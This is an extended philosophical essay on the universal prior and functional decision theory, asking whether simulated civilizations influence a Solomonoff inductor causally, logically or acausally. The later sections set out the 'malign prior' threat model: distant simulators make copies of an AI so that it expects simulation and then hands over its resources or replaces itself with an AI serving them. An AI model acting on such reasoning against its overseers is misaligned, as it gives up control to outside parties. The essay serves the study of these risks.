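Suppose the simulators in fact write 0. Then the 11-bit program provably outputs 0, so the claim "if it had output 1, the probability would have been 2/7" has a mathematically false first part. Philosophers call such a conditional a counterpossible. On the standard account, a counterfactual is true if its second part holds in all the nearest possible worlds where its first part does. There are no such worlds here, so the claim is true by default, and so is "if it had output 1, the probability would have been 0". If both are true, neither shows that the probability depends on the output.

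In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, compares FDT's suppositions to proofs by contradiction. A mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime accepts whatever follows, including contradictions. Everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so by this standard, if the program does not output 1, supposing that it does would imply that the target has a probability of 2/7, that it has a probability of 0, and that a round square exists. MacAskill adds that the nearest world in which 6288 and 1048 do not add up to 7336 would have laws of nature radically unlike ours, and perhaps no atoms. An agent who imagined such worlds would have no reason to prefer one to another.

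Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of counterpossibles. But they regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. This helps simulators who have not yet decided, since either output is possible as far as they know, but it doesn't tell them how to work out what would happen if the output were 1. If they ask only what they would expect on learning that the output is 1, they are using an ordinary conditional probability, and *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that this turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT. Suppose a gene makes people likely to take two boxes, and the predictor checks only for the gene. Learning that your algorithm takes one box would suggest that you lack the gene and will be rich, although the box's contents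 do not depend on your algorithm.

Some philosophers have extended causal models to mathematics. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* lists Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley's work on mathematical explanation among accounts that put necessary facts in the nodes of such a model. An intervention then works as it does for physical variables. In the toy case, we replace the equation that gives F its actual value with F = 1, and keep O = F and P = (2/7) × O. This gives P = 2/7. We don't also derive that there is a round square, because we follow only these equations and not everything that the falsehood implies.

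The choice of equations is hard to justify. F is provably 1 if and only if O is 1, and that equivalence has no direction. The arrow runs from F to O because the program works through the simulators' deliberation before it reads the cell. That is a good reason, but it depends on how one particular program computes the bit. Pearl has methods for inferring causal arrows from observation and experiment, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares have no equivalent for logical arrows and suggest that finding one may be FDT's largest open problem.

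Schwarz also doubts that beliefs revised under an impossible supposition still obey the laws of probability. Simulators who suppose that the program outputs 1 will presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic. But arithmetic entails that the program outputs 0, so they would be certain of the premises but not of what follows from them. Kocurek replies that we should distinguish the agent's use of logical terms from the theorist's. Under the supposition, the agent's terms can change meaning while the theorist's keep their classical meanings, and the agent's probabilities still obey the usual axioms as the theorist states them. On this view, supposing something impossible means reinterpreting some of the words that describe it. Kocurek admits that this account is incomplete, because only some reinterpretations are reasonable and context determines which.

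Schwarz also asks what stays the same when we suppose a different output. If FDT had recommended another act in one problem, would it still recommend the same acts in others? This matters for the simulators because a civilization that writes 1 now might also have written different bits earlier. The inductor would then have discarded its program, and the 1 would have no effect. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula avoids this by giving the procedure a separate node for each input, so we can change the latest decision and leave the earlier ones in place. But while the formula lets us assume that the earlier decisions stay the same, it does not justify that assumption.

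### Choosing by proof

UDT researchers have tried to avoid impossible suppositions by designing agents that choose by proof. Such an agent has a complete description of its environment, including itself. For each act, it searches for a proof that "if I do this, my payoff will be that", and then does the act with the highest payoff. Simulators of this kind could prove that if their procedure returns 1, the program outputs 1 and the inductor assigns 2/7. This "if" is the ordinary mathematical one, so a conditional is true whenever its first part is false.

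This leads to the five-and-ten problem. An agent may take either a $5 note or a $10 note. Suppose the first statement it proves is "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0", so it takes the 5. Both halves of the statement are then true, the second because the agent never takes the 10. The agent has acted on a sound proof and still chosen the smaller note.

Such a proof can exist because the agent's design can allow its proof system to prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. Whether the agent finds this proof before a sensible one depends on the order of its search.

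A common repair adds the rule that if the agent proves it will not do some act, it does that act at once. A proof that it will not take the 10 would therefore make it take the 10, and the system could prove that too, so a consistent system has no such proof within the range of the search. If the search is long enough, the system also can't prove the absurd conditional that taking the 10 yields 0. It can already prove that taking the 10 yields 10, so the two proofs together would show that the agent does not take it. Abram Demski, a researcher who replied at length to MacAskill, points to a related design called modal UDT. It defines what is possible by what the agent can prove, so even a deterministic agent has a clear set of options to compare.

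For the simulators, this gives "if we wrote 1" a definite meaning as long as they cannot prove what they will write. Someone outside who has a stronger proof system, or who runs the program to the end, can prove what the simulators will write. For that person, every conditional about the bit the simulators did not write is again true by default. Logical control in this sense depends on what the deliberating agent can prove, so it cannot be found by inspecting the program from outside.

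### Whether an ordinary supposition would do

Schwarz asks why FDT needs an impossible supposition, since an agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice, and such agents are possible. Kocurek develops the idea by letting the phrase "the agent's decision procedure" refer to different functions in different possible worlds, much as "the tallest building in town" can refer to different buildings. "The agent's decision procedure returns 1" may then be false without being impossible. This reading works for most people, because they do not know which function describes their decisions, and FDT still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Kocurek thinks impossible suppositions are necessary only for agents who are certain which function they compute, such as artificial agents that can read their own source code.

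This solution doesn't carry over to the simulators. A civilization that writes 1 where the actual one writes 0 lives in a different program. The universal prior already includes that program, weighted by its length, and it includes the 11-bit program with its output of 0 whichever of the two the simulators inhabit. The value of M is the same in every possible world, so no ordinary supposition about the simulators can change it. If they suppose that they are different people, they are only supposing that they live in a program that corresponds to another term in the same sum. Anyone who claims that their choice affects the prior itself has to make sense of the impossible supposition.

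### Which things run the same algorithm

MacAskill also denies that there is any objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. In his example, a foreign calculator displays a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the sign has its usual meaning abroad, the two calculators compute different functions, but if it has the opposite meaning there, they compute the same function in different notation. MacAskill concludes that FDT's advice depends on an arbitrary choice about how to read symbols.

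The definition of the prior removes part of this problem. It specifies the machine U and assigns weights to strings of bits, so identifying the program the inductor is weighing requires no interpretation. The foreign calculator resembles the mirror-image programs in Cohen's objection, which reverse the cell instead of copying it. A copying program and a reversing program are different strings with opposite outputs, but both contain the simulators' deliberation, and their outputs depend on it.

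The base instance is harder, because an independent universe does not come with a string. Whether it computes the same function as the 11-bit program depends on how its states map to the program's. MacAskill notes that on most accounts of physical computation, one process can run many algorithms at once. If some process in the US economy happened to have the same structure as FDT's algorithm, an agent who imagined a different output for the algorithm would also have to imagine a different economy. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must rule this out, but believes we need such an account anyway, because questions such as whether an organism is suffering also depend on which computation is taking place.

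### Objections to acting on logical control

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. Long ago, a predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times ran a simulation of you, and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. She left a note saying that it took Right. You are the last person in the universe and will never face such a choice again. FDT recommends Left, because if your algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, that an agent who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best one.

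Demski replies that FDT evaluates a choice by the probabilities before the agent saw the boxes. By that standard, someone who takes Left and burns is like a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour. Schwarz raises a similar objection to FDT with the case of an agent who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under FDT, she should refuse, because people who refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz calls this advice insane but admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse.

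One can side with MacAskill and still accept that the influence is logical. In Bomb, both sides can agree that the agent and the simulation compute the same function. They disagree about whether that gives her a reason to take Left once she has seen the bomb.

In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man probably would not exist, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children. The case is strange because FDT treats the two men's choices as linked even though they need share only a theory of choice. The simulators' case requires much less of FDT, since the base and run instances share every step of their history.

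### Logical control and causation

FDT agents may seem deluded in thinking they can control mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that CDT agents are no better off, since in a deterministic world an agent can take only one act, yet CDT tells her to imagine taking others. They argue that any principled objection to control over a function's output would also rule out control over one's own acts. Schwarz disagrees, arguing that someone who wonders what would happen if she took one box can imagine a possible world in which her decision function returns "one box". *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* adds that CDT does not hold the initial conditions fixed, so it never has to combine them with an act they exclude.

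Demski thinks CDT will eventually face the problem because "physics is math". That claim is speculative about our universe, but it is true of the simulated one by construction. Its physics is a rule, and the program specifies its starting state. If the simulators write 0, then their writing 1 from the same starting state under the same rule is as impossible as the program outputting 1. A causal theorist can imagine a different starting state or let the rule fail once, but the 11-bit program does not compute the resulting history. The technician in the interventionist test made this kind of change physically.

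Within a single run, the causal and logical views describe the same dependence. The logical graph has F where the causal equations had the simulators' decision, and the path from there to the target's act is the same. But a causal intervention changes one machine and leaves the value of M and every other instance as they were, whereas a logical intervention changes the output wherever anything computes it.

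Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether functions exist as objects in addition to the things that compute them. They say they introduce such an object only to simplify their explanation, and that one could instead describe the decision-makers as depending on each other. So a sceptic can agree that the instances must match and still use the word "influence" only for what happens inside each machine. In that sense, the run simulators would influence the target but the base simulators would not.

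## The view that the influence is acausal

Several writers on the universal prior call the simulators' influence acausal. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, uses the phrase "acausal attack" in comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* and says the attack's structure resembles acausal bargaining between the simulators and the target. Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) also uses the term and names the two universes. Adversaria is a simple universe whose civilization wants to influence other universes, perhaps because it cares about all the computable ones. In Predictoria, somebody predicts with the universal prior.

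The word "acausal" has at least three meanings in this setting. One is that no signal passes between the parties in either direction. This is true of two civilizations whose galaxies are moving apart too fast for light to cross the gap, and of the base simulators and the target.

"Acausal" can also refer to one-sided modelling, in which someone acts on a model of a party they never observe. The simulators do this when they choose a bit by working out what the target would do with it. A householder also does this when she leaves a light on while she is away to deter burglars she never meets, and the light deters them by ordinary causation. One-sided modelling describes why somebody acts, and the act may still have causal effects. In the simulators' case, the acausal influence is the one the target has on their choice.

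In the strictest sense, "acausal" means mutual prediction, where each party bases its choice on a prediction of the other's, as acausal trade requires. EA Forum's *Acausal trade* describes such trade as a speculative form of cooperation between agents who can't communicate or causally affect each other, but who benefit each other by predicting what the other wants and doing it. Suppose one isolated civilization wants more poems to exist anywhere, and another wants more gardens. The poetry lovers plant gardens because they predict that the garden lovers will write poems if and only if they expect the gardens. The garden lovers reason the same way, and both get more of what they want.

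Xu describes a similar relation among the simulators. If 100 equally influential civilizations want to push one prediction in different directions, their efforts may cancel out. Each could instead push with a probability of 1 per cent and gain, on average, a hundredth of the resources at stake, or they could trade acausally and all push in one agreed direction. Whether the simulators and the target are also related by mutual prediction depends on how the simulators exert their influence.

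### Influence through copies

So far the simulators have influenced the target by writing bits to an output channel. They could also make many copies of the target's situation, each containing a copy of the target. Neither the copies nor the original could tell which they are. If the original thinks the copies exist, it has to allow that it may be one of them, which gives it a reason to please whoever is running them.

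Yudkowsky describes this route in the Arbital page *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*. He considers an AI that is supposed to do what its programmers really want, and so has to form beliefs about what causes the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence simulates so many copies of this AI that a simulation becomes the most likely cause of the keystrokes. The superintelligence can then decide what is true in the AI's most probable environment, including what the "programmers" want. This is worthwhile for the superintelligence if the simulations take few resources compared with those the AI will later control. A comment on the page credits the general idea to Rolf Nelson, who had suggested that a friendly AI might use simulations in this way against an unfriendly one.

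Suppose, for example, that the target can hand over its resources. The original would lose 90 by doing so. A copy would lose nothing, because its resources are simulated, and the simulators would give it a reward worth 10. If the target thinks it is a copy with probability s, handing over brings an expected gain of 10s and an expected loss of 90(1 − s), so it should hand over when s exceeds 0.9. If it considers itself equally likely to be the original or any one of the copies, it is indifferent when there are nine copies and should hand over its resources when there are ten, even though the original then loses 90 and gets no reward.

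Even a target that follows causal decision theory will hand over its resources if it is confident enough that it is a copy, because a copy that does so causes its own reward.

Yudkowsky points out that the AI's own model of the superintelligence does the immediate harm. The superintelligence never touches the original AI, and an AI that never thought about distant superintelligences would not respond to them. He expects the method to work under three conditions:

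- The AI reasons about what causes its sense data.
- It expects distant superintelligences to care about its part of the world and to follow logical decision theories, the family that includes FDT.
- Its goals are of a kind that new beliefs about its surroundings can redirect.

The condition about decision theories explains why the superintelligence would make the copies. The superintelligence regards its decision to make them as logically correlated with the AI's prediction of that decision, so it acts as if making the copies would lead the AI to expect them. Yudkowsky notes that the superintelligence would prefer to have the AI expect the copies without actually making them. A commenter on the page replies that an AI with a good enough model would not expect copies that the superintelligence wasn't going to make, so the superintelligence would really make them.

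The target therefore has to know something about its possible simulators. Kosoy uses "metacosmology" to mean the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what the resulting civilizations tend to do. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy says that how much metacosmology an AI knows determines how much risk it poses through the influence of potential simulators.

Kosoy illustrates the reasoning with an allegory. Wizards summon an immensely intelligent being to save their world. The being wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid in a nearby village, or some water in the sea. The laws of the wizards' world don't explain this, but a simulation would, since simulators have an obvious interest in the viewpoint of a being on whom so much depends. The being concludes that it is in a simulation and starts doing what the simulators want. The milkmaid lives in the same world but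 has less reason to draw this conclusion, because simulators would gain little by copying her.

### What the copies weigh in the prior

The calculation with ten copies counted the copies, but a Solomonoff inductor weighs programs by their length. Wyeth used to think that this weighting protected the inductor. If there were good grounds for the universal prior to favor a simulation, everyone else would also have good grounds to expect one, and it would be odd to call the simulators' influence an attack.

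Wyeth came to a different view after noticing that the prior has no bias towards data that a predictor would receive. Under the prior, the inductor's data might come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so an honest program must use bits to locate the target's sensors. Adversaria's civilization cares only about decision-makers, so a program that computes Adversaria saves most of those bits. Wyeth likens the inductor's reasoning to an old style of argument for God: it is surprising that you are a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe with you in mind.

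In AXRP's podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy suggests how large the saving could be. The simulators run a copy of the AI and record what it observes in something that is easy to describe in terms of basic physics, such as the spins of electrons. If this saves 100 bits, their program gains a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ over the honest one, and the AI becomes practically certain that it is in a simulation. This method combines the two routes, since the simulators copy the target's situation and write the copy's observations to an output channel.

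Wei Dai compared the two kinds of program in a reply that Wyeth quotes at length. Dai assumes that both universes have the same laws of physics, P, and that Adversaria's civilization builds a trillion full replicas of Predictoria, with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. If K stands for the length of the shortest description, the lengths of the programs are

original: K(P) + K(Predictoria's starting state, given P) + K(pointer to the planet)

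one replica: K(P) + K(Adversaria's starting state, given P) + K(pointer to the replica)

As in Xu's argument about the plan to mislead, the replica's program needs no extra bits for Adversaria's technology or intentions. Dai concludes that each replica has roughly the same weight as the original, so together the replicas far outweigh it. The conclusion requires that civilizations like Adversaria's are not too rare, though Dai thinks the number of replicas each one can build would more than make up for some scarcity.

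The prior limits what the simulators gain by building more replicas. Suppose the starting states take equally many bits to describe, and every pointer is 60 bits long. A trillion replicas (about 2⁴⁰) then have a combined weight about 2⁴⁰ times the original's. But no minimal program is the beginning of another, so at most 2⁶⁰ pointers within one universe can be 60 bits long. If the simulators build more replicas than that, some pointers must be longer, and the total weight never exceeds 2⁶⁰ times the original's. Under a head count, they could raise the odds without limit.

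The simulators also lose replicas over time, because a replica stops fitting the data whenever they intervene in it and nothing unusual happens in Predictoria. Dai answers that they can stop that replica and use the same resources for a new one, starting from an untouched simulation of Predictoria's latest state, so the replicas' total weight need not fall. Wyeth replies that the simulators would intervene at pivotal moments, which have short descriptions. Because the number of short descriptions is limited, pivotal moments become rarer, and Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in this kind of simulation. But that could take many years, and until then fear of the simulators might affect important decisions.

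Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. Some of the obstacles Wyeth lists concern the reasoning that acausal influence depends on. People in Predictoria can probably reason only roughly about Adversaria. Civilizations like Adversaria's may also struggle to coordinate with one another, since none of them can compute the universal prior.

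### Controlling the copies and reaching the original

Inside Adversaria, the simulators' control over the copies is causal. They arrange what each copy sees, watch what it does, and reward or punish it, as an experimenter does with a rat in a maze.

The simulators cannot causally affect the original. Suppose we intervene in the base universe so that the simulators stop rewarding the copies, and hold everything in the original's world fixed. The original would still hand over its resources, because it would still expect the reward. It would do the same if it were wrong about Adversaria and no civilization had ever evolved there. And if it had never thought about simulators, a trillion copies would not have changed its behaviour.

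A defender of the logical view can still find a dependence here, because what the base simulators do is a mathematical fact that the original is trying to work out. If the original reasons well, its expectations will match what the simulators do. But it has only a rough theory of a whole class of civilizations, not an exact copy of the simulators' deliberation, so their influence on it is only as strong as that theory is accurate.

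If the original's inductor really runs the program that computes Adversaria, however, the simulators, the copies and the rewards are all patterns in a machine in the original's own world. In Kosoy's example, something wonderful happens in the simulation if the AI replaces itself with a different AI, and something horrible happens if it does not. The inductor predicts the same for the original, which therefore replaces itself. The prediction soon turns out to be false, but by then the new AI is in charge and does what the simulators want. Although the original was never a copy, the simulators caused its belief by what they did to the copies, just as setting the cell caused the 2/7 on the screen. Kosoy and Christiano disagree about whether an inductor would simulate such a civilization or only reason about it.

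### Whether the copies make it a trade

One objection to calling this acausal bargaining is that an agent can believe it may be in a simulation without trading with the simulators. The garden lovers and the poetry lovers both gain from their arrangement, but here the original target gives up its resources and gets nothing, while the copies get a reward that their own acts cause. This seems closer to deceiving the target than to bargaining with it.

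The influence doesn't have to involve deception. Commenters on the Arbital page disagree about whether the target is making a mistake. One argues that giving every observer equal probability is a failure of learning, because an AI that has wrongly expected a hundred times to find itself in a simulation ought to notice the pattern. Another asks how the belief can be an error if distant superintelligences really create millions of copies of the target. A target that cares what happens to its copies may also think it has gained something, since its policy of complying earns them rewards.

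One way to make an agent ignore acausal trades works against ordinary distant partners but fails against simulators. The agent's designers could let a random event decide whether to switch it on, and have it value only the difference that being on makes. A distant partner can't observe the event, so it makes the same offer either way, and the agent gives the offer no weight because the benefit would have come even if it had stayed off. With simulators, the random event happens inside their simulation, so they can observe it and reward the agent only if it is on. An agent that is unsure whether it is in a simulation will therefore take the simulators' wishes into account, in effect trading with parties outside its world.

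Kosoy's comparison with bargaining therefore describes the structure accurately, even if the exchange is lopsided. The simulators make copies only because they predict the original will respond, and the original responds only because it predicts the simulators will reward compliance. A commenter on Wyeth's post similarly says that an agent will simulate all of a target's observations only if it expects to gain some influence over the target by doing so. A target that would ignore its copies might thus never be copied.

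### A target that does not respond

The comparison with bargaining works less well for the output channel. In the toy case, the inductor adds up weights and the target acts if the total exceeds one quarter. The target never considers what the simulators want or what they will do in return.

To test for mutual prediction, we can replace the simulators and see whether the target behaves differently. Suppose we replace the simulators' program with a lifeless 11-bit program that happens to output 1 next. The screen still shows 2/7 and the target still acts, so its act was not a response to anybody's choice as such. Now suppose that, in the copying case, we replace the simulators who reward their copies with ones who ignore what the copies do. A target that learns of this will keep its resources, so its original decision to hand them over was a response to a prediction of what the simulators would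 choose.

Only the simulators adapt their choice to the other party, because the target would treat the 2/7 in the same way if it came from the lifeless program. This is true even if the inductor works out the simulators' bit by reasoning about them, and so predicts their choice just as they predict the target's.

An alternative ending to Kosoy's allegory illustrates this. The being uses its estimate of the simulators' desires to forecast how they will alter its world, instead of serving them. The forecast may lead it to do what they want, but it has no wish to please them. Another commenter on Wyeth's post suggests leaving the simulation out of the description, since from the agent's perspective, its world model would just predict disaster for most of its available actions.

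The two routes also differ in how much they depend on Solomonoff induction. Matolcsi argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that Christiano's argument depends little on induction and that a more general argument can replace it. That is plausible for copying, which requires only a target that wonders where it is. The output channel, however, matters only if someone's predictions depend on what programs output.

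The table below shows how the three meanings apply to each case, on the assumption that the target in the copying cases acts to earn the simulators' reward.

| Influence | No contact | One-sided modelling | Mutual prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run instance on the target, through the output channel | No | Yes | No |
| Base instance on the target, through the output channel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simulators on the copies | No | No | No |
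| Run instance on the original, through copies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Base instance on the original, through copies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the base simulators' influence through copies is acausal in all three senses. When a machine runs the 11-bit program and the target acts on the 2/7, the influence is acausal only in the sense that the simulators never observe the target.

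## Does the inductor run the simulators or only reason about them?

On the causal view, the simulators influence the target because a machine in the target's world runs their program until they write their bit. An inductor needs to know that bit to make its prediction, but it might find out without running the program. Whether it runs the program depends on the kind of inductor. An exact inductor uses the whole universal prior, which would take a computer more powerful than any Turing machine. A bounded inductor runs every program of up to n bits for T steps and ignores everything else. A reasoning inductor infers what such programs would probably output, as a physicist can tell that a pendulum will come to rest without calculating every swing.

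### An exact inductor

The universal prior is uncomputable because some programs run forever without producing another bit, and no general method can identify all of them. An exact inductor would therefore need hypercomputation, the ability to solve problems that no Turing machine can solve. One hypothetical device with this ability is a halting oracle, which can determine whether any given program will ever stop.

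An inductor with a halting oracle could find M(x) to any precision. It would write a program that runs all other programs in parallel, adds up the weights of those whose output begins with x, and stops if the total exceeds one half. It would then ask the oracle whether this program stops, without running it. If the answer is yes, M(x) is above one half and the next question uses three quarters; if no, the next question uses one quarter. Ten questions narrow M(x) to a range about a thousandth wide.

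Nothing in this procedure runs the simulators, though the oracle's answers depend on what they write. The oracle's definition doesn't specify how it gets its answers. A different imaginary hypercomputer would run the simulators. Its first step takes one second and each later step takes half as long as the one before, so it completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. While it works, the simulators are patterns in its states, as they would be in an ordinary computer.

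In the toy case, both devices give a probability of 2/7 if the simulators write 1, because both give the value of M. The logical view therefore applies to every exact inductor. The causal view applies to inductors that run their programs, but it can't be applied to a bare oracle until somebody explains how the oracle gets its answers.

### A bounded inductor

Suppose the 11-bit program in the toy case takes s steps to reach the bit the simulators choose. If T is at least s, the bounded inductor gives the same prediction as before, 2/7 or 0.

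If T is smaller than s, the inductor stops the program before it outputs the next bit. If the program has already reproduced the data so far, it keeps its 2/7 of the weight but supports neither prediction, so 0 gets 5/7, 1 gets nothing, and rescaling makes 0 certain. If it hasn't, the other two programs hold 4/5 and 1/5 of the weight, and both predict 0. In both cases, the probability of a 1 is zero whatever the simulators would have written.

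The simulators then have no causal influence. The machine may have computed the early history of their universe, but it stops before they decide anything, so its memory never holds a decision that a technician could change. The simulators also have no logical influence on this target. Their choice still affects the value of M, but the target depends on a shorter sum, and no term in that sum depends on the choice.

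Any bounded inductor that we could build would stop before it ran the simulators. Xu's guess of 16 bytes for a universe with simulators comes to 128 bits, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ strings of that length to try. Running time is also a problem. If simulators in a Game of Life grid a billion cells on each side wrote their bit after a trillion generations, a straightforward simulation would need 10³⁰ cell updates. A computer that made 10¹⁸ updates a second would spend more than 30,000 years on this one program. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* allows that a universe with vastly more computing power might use a close approximation to the prior as soon as somebody there thought of it. Simulators who hope for causal influence have to look for targets in universes like that.

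The speed prior is a less strict way to limit running time. It penalizes each program for the logarithm of its running time as well as for its length. If each doubling of the running time halves a program's weight, 10³⁰ steps divide the weight by about 2¹⁰⁰. The simulators' universe has to run for a very long time before they can predict anything useful, so their program's weight is likely to be reduced more than its competitors' weights.

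Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that this penalty would be enough. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor imagines aliens who keep real planets like Earth as zoos and influence what people on them say. A program that attributes the data to such a zoo can reason abstractly about how likely Earth is to be in one, without representing the aliens' universe. This reasoning may be short and fast.

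Suppose the time limit excludes the 11-bit program, but the mixture also contains a fast 13-bit program that has fitted the data so far. This program contains a theory of simple universes and outputs what that theory implies the simulators would write. The 10-bit, 12-bit and 13-bit programs have weights in the ratio 8:2:1, so if the theory implies a 1, the inductor gives 1 a probability of 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A target with a threshold of one quarter no longer acts, but one with a threshold of one twentieth does.

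A commenter asks whether the abstract reasoner would still have to simulate the aliens to determine what they would write. If it would, the time limit excludes the reasoner too. Otherwise, its output is an educated guess, and it would output a 1 even if the real simulators had written 0 for some reason missing from its theory. A bounded inductor can thus contain a reasoning inductor as one of its programs. The machine then runs a theory of the simulators, and whether it also runs the simulators depends on how detailed the theory is.

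### The exchange between Christiano and Kosoy

Christiano and Kosoy discussed this question in the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Christiano thinks the problem is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, because it arises only for an inductor that is far weaker than the agents inside its hypotheses. An inductor that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is using its resources badly, since it should be as smart as those resources allow. Deleting the malign hypotheses would not help, because it would make the inductor even less capable.

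Kosoy replied that the inductor "doesn't literally simulate the attacker". It uses metacosmology, its theory of civilizations in simple universes, to infer what the attacker would do, and this inference need not waste anything.

Christiano and Kosoy are describing different inductors. Christiano's complaint is hard to answer when the inductor searches through programs and runs them. A machine that can run somebody else's civilization for 10³⁰ steps could have used those steps for its own thinking. Kosoy has in mind an inductor that reasons about programs instead of running them. Christiano accepted that the situation is better when an agent reasons about Solomonoff induction than when Solomonoff induction describes how the agent reasons. But Christiano still thought this was a poor way to learn about the world, because if other agents have learned something useful, it would be better to learn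 the same lessons directly than to reason about those agents.

Kosoy answered with a hypothetical case. Physics does not explain the value of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. If metacosmology did explain it, because simulators like to simulate worlds with exactly that value, then an AI with this evidence would have good reason to think about its world by thinking about simulators. So whether thinking about simulators is wasteful depends on what it explains.

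Christiano also grants that reasoning about the simulators instead of running them does not make an agent safe. In Christiano's view, a creature in a computable universe would face a similar problem if it used mathematics to estimate features of the universal prior. It would not run any simulators, but if it concluded that they control much of the prior and would write 1, it would expect a 1.

In this case the simulators' influence fits the acausal description but not the causal one, because no instance of them runs in the target's world and nothing travels there from any universe where they exist independently. Their choice matters to the prediction only because a machine reasons about it. The logical description fits to the extent that the machine would have reached a different conclusion if they had chosen differently.

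That extent may be small for any one civilization. Kosoy emphasizes that even a very intelligent being could not predict a whole universe in much detail and would have to rely on statistical properties of many universes. Suppose the inductor estimates that 90 per cent of a million relevant civilizations would write 1. If one of them decided on 0 instead, the true figure would change by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, and the estimate wouldn't change at all, since the inductor never examined that civilization. The blogger nostalgebraist compares such a civilization to someone who raises a hand to say they are an exception when nobody is looking. But if the civilizations all reason the same way, their shared reasoning determines the general tendency, and an agent who follows functional decision theory could regard herself as choosing for all of them.

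### When an inference becomes a run

The more detailed the inductor's reasoning about the simulators is, the harder it is to distinguish from running them. At one extreme, the inductor might apply a rule of thumb, such as "civilizations in this position usually write 1". At the other, it might prove, cell by cell and generation by generation, what the simulators' universe looks like up to the moment when they write. The proof would contain every state of that universe up to then, each derived from the one before, so it would be odd to say that a machine that worked through it hadn't run the program.

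Chalmers's condition helps with the cases in between. It requires that a machine's states mirror the program's states and cause one another accordingly. A rule of thumb doesn't meet this condition because it has no states that correspond to the simulators' weighing of reasons.

An inference can also reproduce the simulators' deliberation without reproducing the cells. Suppose the inductor represents the simulators' options, their belief about the target's threshold and the value they place on the target's act, and derives their decision by the same steps they would take. If a technician changed the represented threshold from one quarter to one half, the derived decision would change just as the simulators' own decision would if their belief changed in the same way. The machine would then be running their deliberation, though not the universe around it. That is enough for the causal view,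 because a decision takes place in the machine and affects the prediction. But the machine would contain none of the history that gave the simulators their aims, so one might doubt that the decision is theirs.

Some software for the Game of Life stores the computed future of each block of cells and looks it up when the same block recurs. If an inductor found the simulators' final bit in a store like this, it would not run the simulators at that moment. But an earlier run would have put the bit there, so the simulators in that run would have caused the prediction after a delay. If the inductor instead derived the bit from general principles, there would be no such earlier run.

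More detailed inferences about the simulators take more computing power, so an inductor with limited resources will tend to use inferences that contain no deliberation. The simulators can then influence it acausally but not causally.

### Nostalgebraist's objection

The simulators have a similar problem, because they need to know what the inductor will do with their bit. In 2024 nostalgebraist argued that they cannot know this about any inductor they can influence. Xu and Christiano describe the simulators as searching for other universes where somebody uses the universal prior. If those universes allow hypercomputation, a civilization in a computable universe can't simulate them. If they are computable, nobody in them can use the universal prior, only a computable substitute.

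The simulators certainly affect the universal prior, since their program is a term in it. But they can't compute it, so they can't tell which effects they would like to have. They may be able to model the substitute, but then someone has to show that their behaviour affects the substitute. Nostalgebraist gives two reasons to doubt that it does.

A simulation that contains its own simulators falls behind them. If the substitute runs the simulators' program, then to learn what it predicts they must simulate a universe containing a machine that runs their universe, which contains their simulation, and so on. Each level also includes irrelevant galaxies and other programs, which slow it down. If the inner copy of their universe advances one year for every thousand years outside, it reaches only its billionth year by the simulators' trillionth. They would be watching the inductor read a cell that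 they had set, or failed to set, 999 billion years earlier. Nostalgebraist allows that they might infer what comes later instead of simulating it, and might guess that an inductor will go on using the same output channel. But to decide what to write, they would have to forecast events in another world over an immense stretch of time.

The other reason is efficiency. The simulators expect people to use the substitute because it is useful in practice, and a useful method gives more weight to programs that answer quickly. The simulators' own program is short but extremely slow, so it would get little or no weight. Nostalgebraist concludes that civilizations like this cannot reason about the universal prior well enough to exploit their influence on it, and have no influence over the practical methods they can reason about.

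Behind both reasons is a general thought about searches. If one candidate in a search understood the whole search well enough to steer it, we could throw away the other candidates and consult that one. The simulators therefore need a gap between what it takes to use a prior and what it takes to understand the prior well enough to control it. Nostalgebraist does not say that no such gap exists, only that presentations of the argument never show that one does. (A separate argument of nostalgebraist's, that would-be simulators are potential targets themselves and so have reason to hold back, is about the target's defences.)

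### Coarse models and approximation from below

One reply is that such gaps are common. Suppose a government consults ten experts. One of them can guess which signals of trustworthiness the officials will look for and where the other nine are weak, and use these guesses to gain influence, without building a copy of the government and hiring ten copies of the experts. A critic pointed out that the other nine can make the same guesses, so each expert has to predict people who are also predicting them. The defender answered that this only makes it a game, and that some people play games better than others. A chess program can choose good moves even if it models the later replies very crudely, for instance as random.

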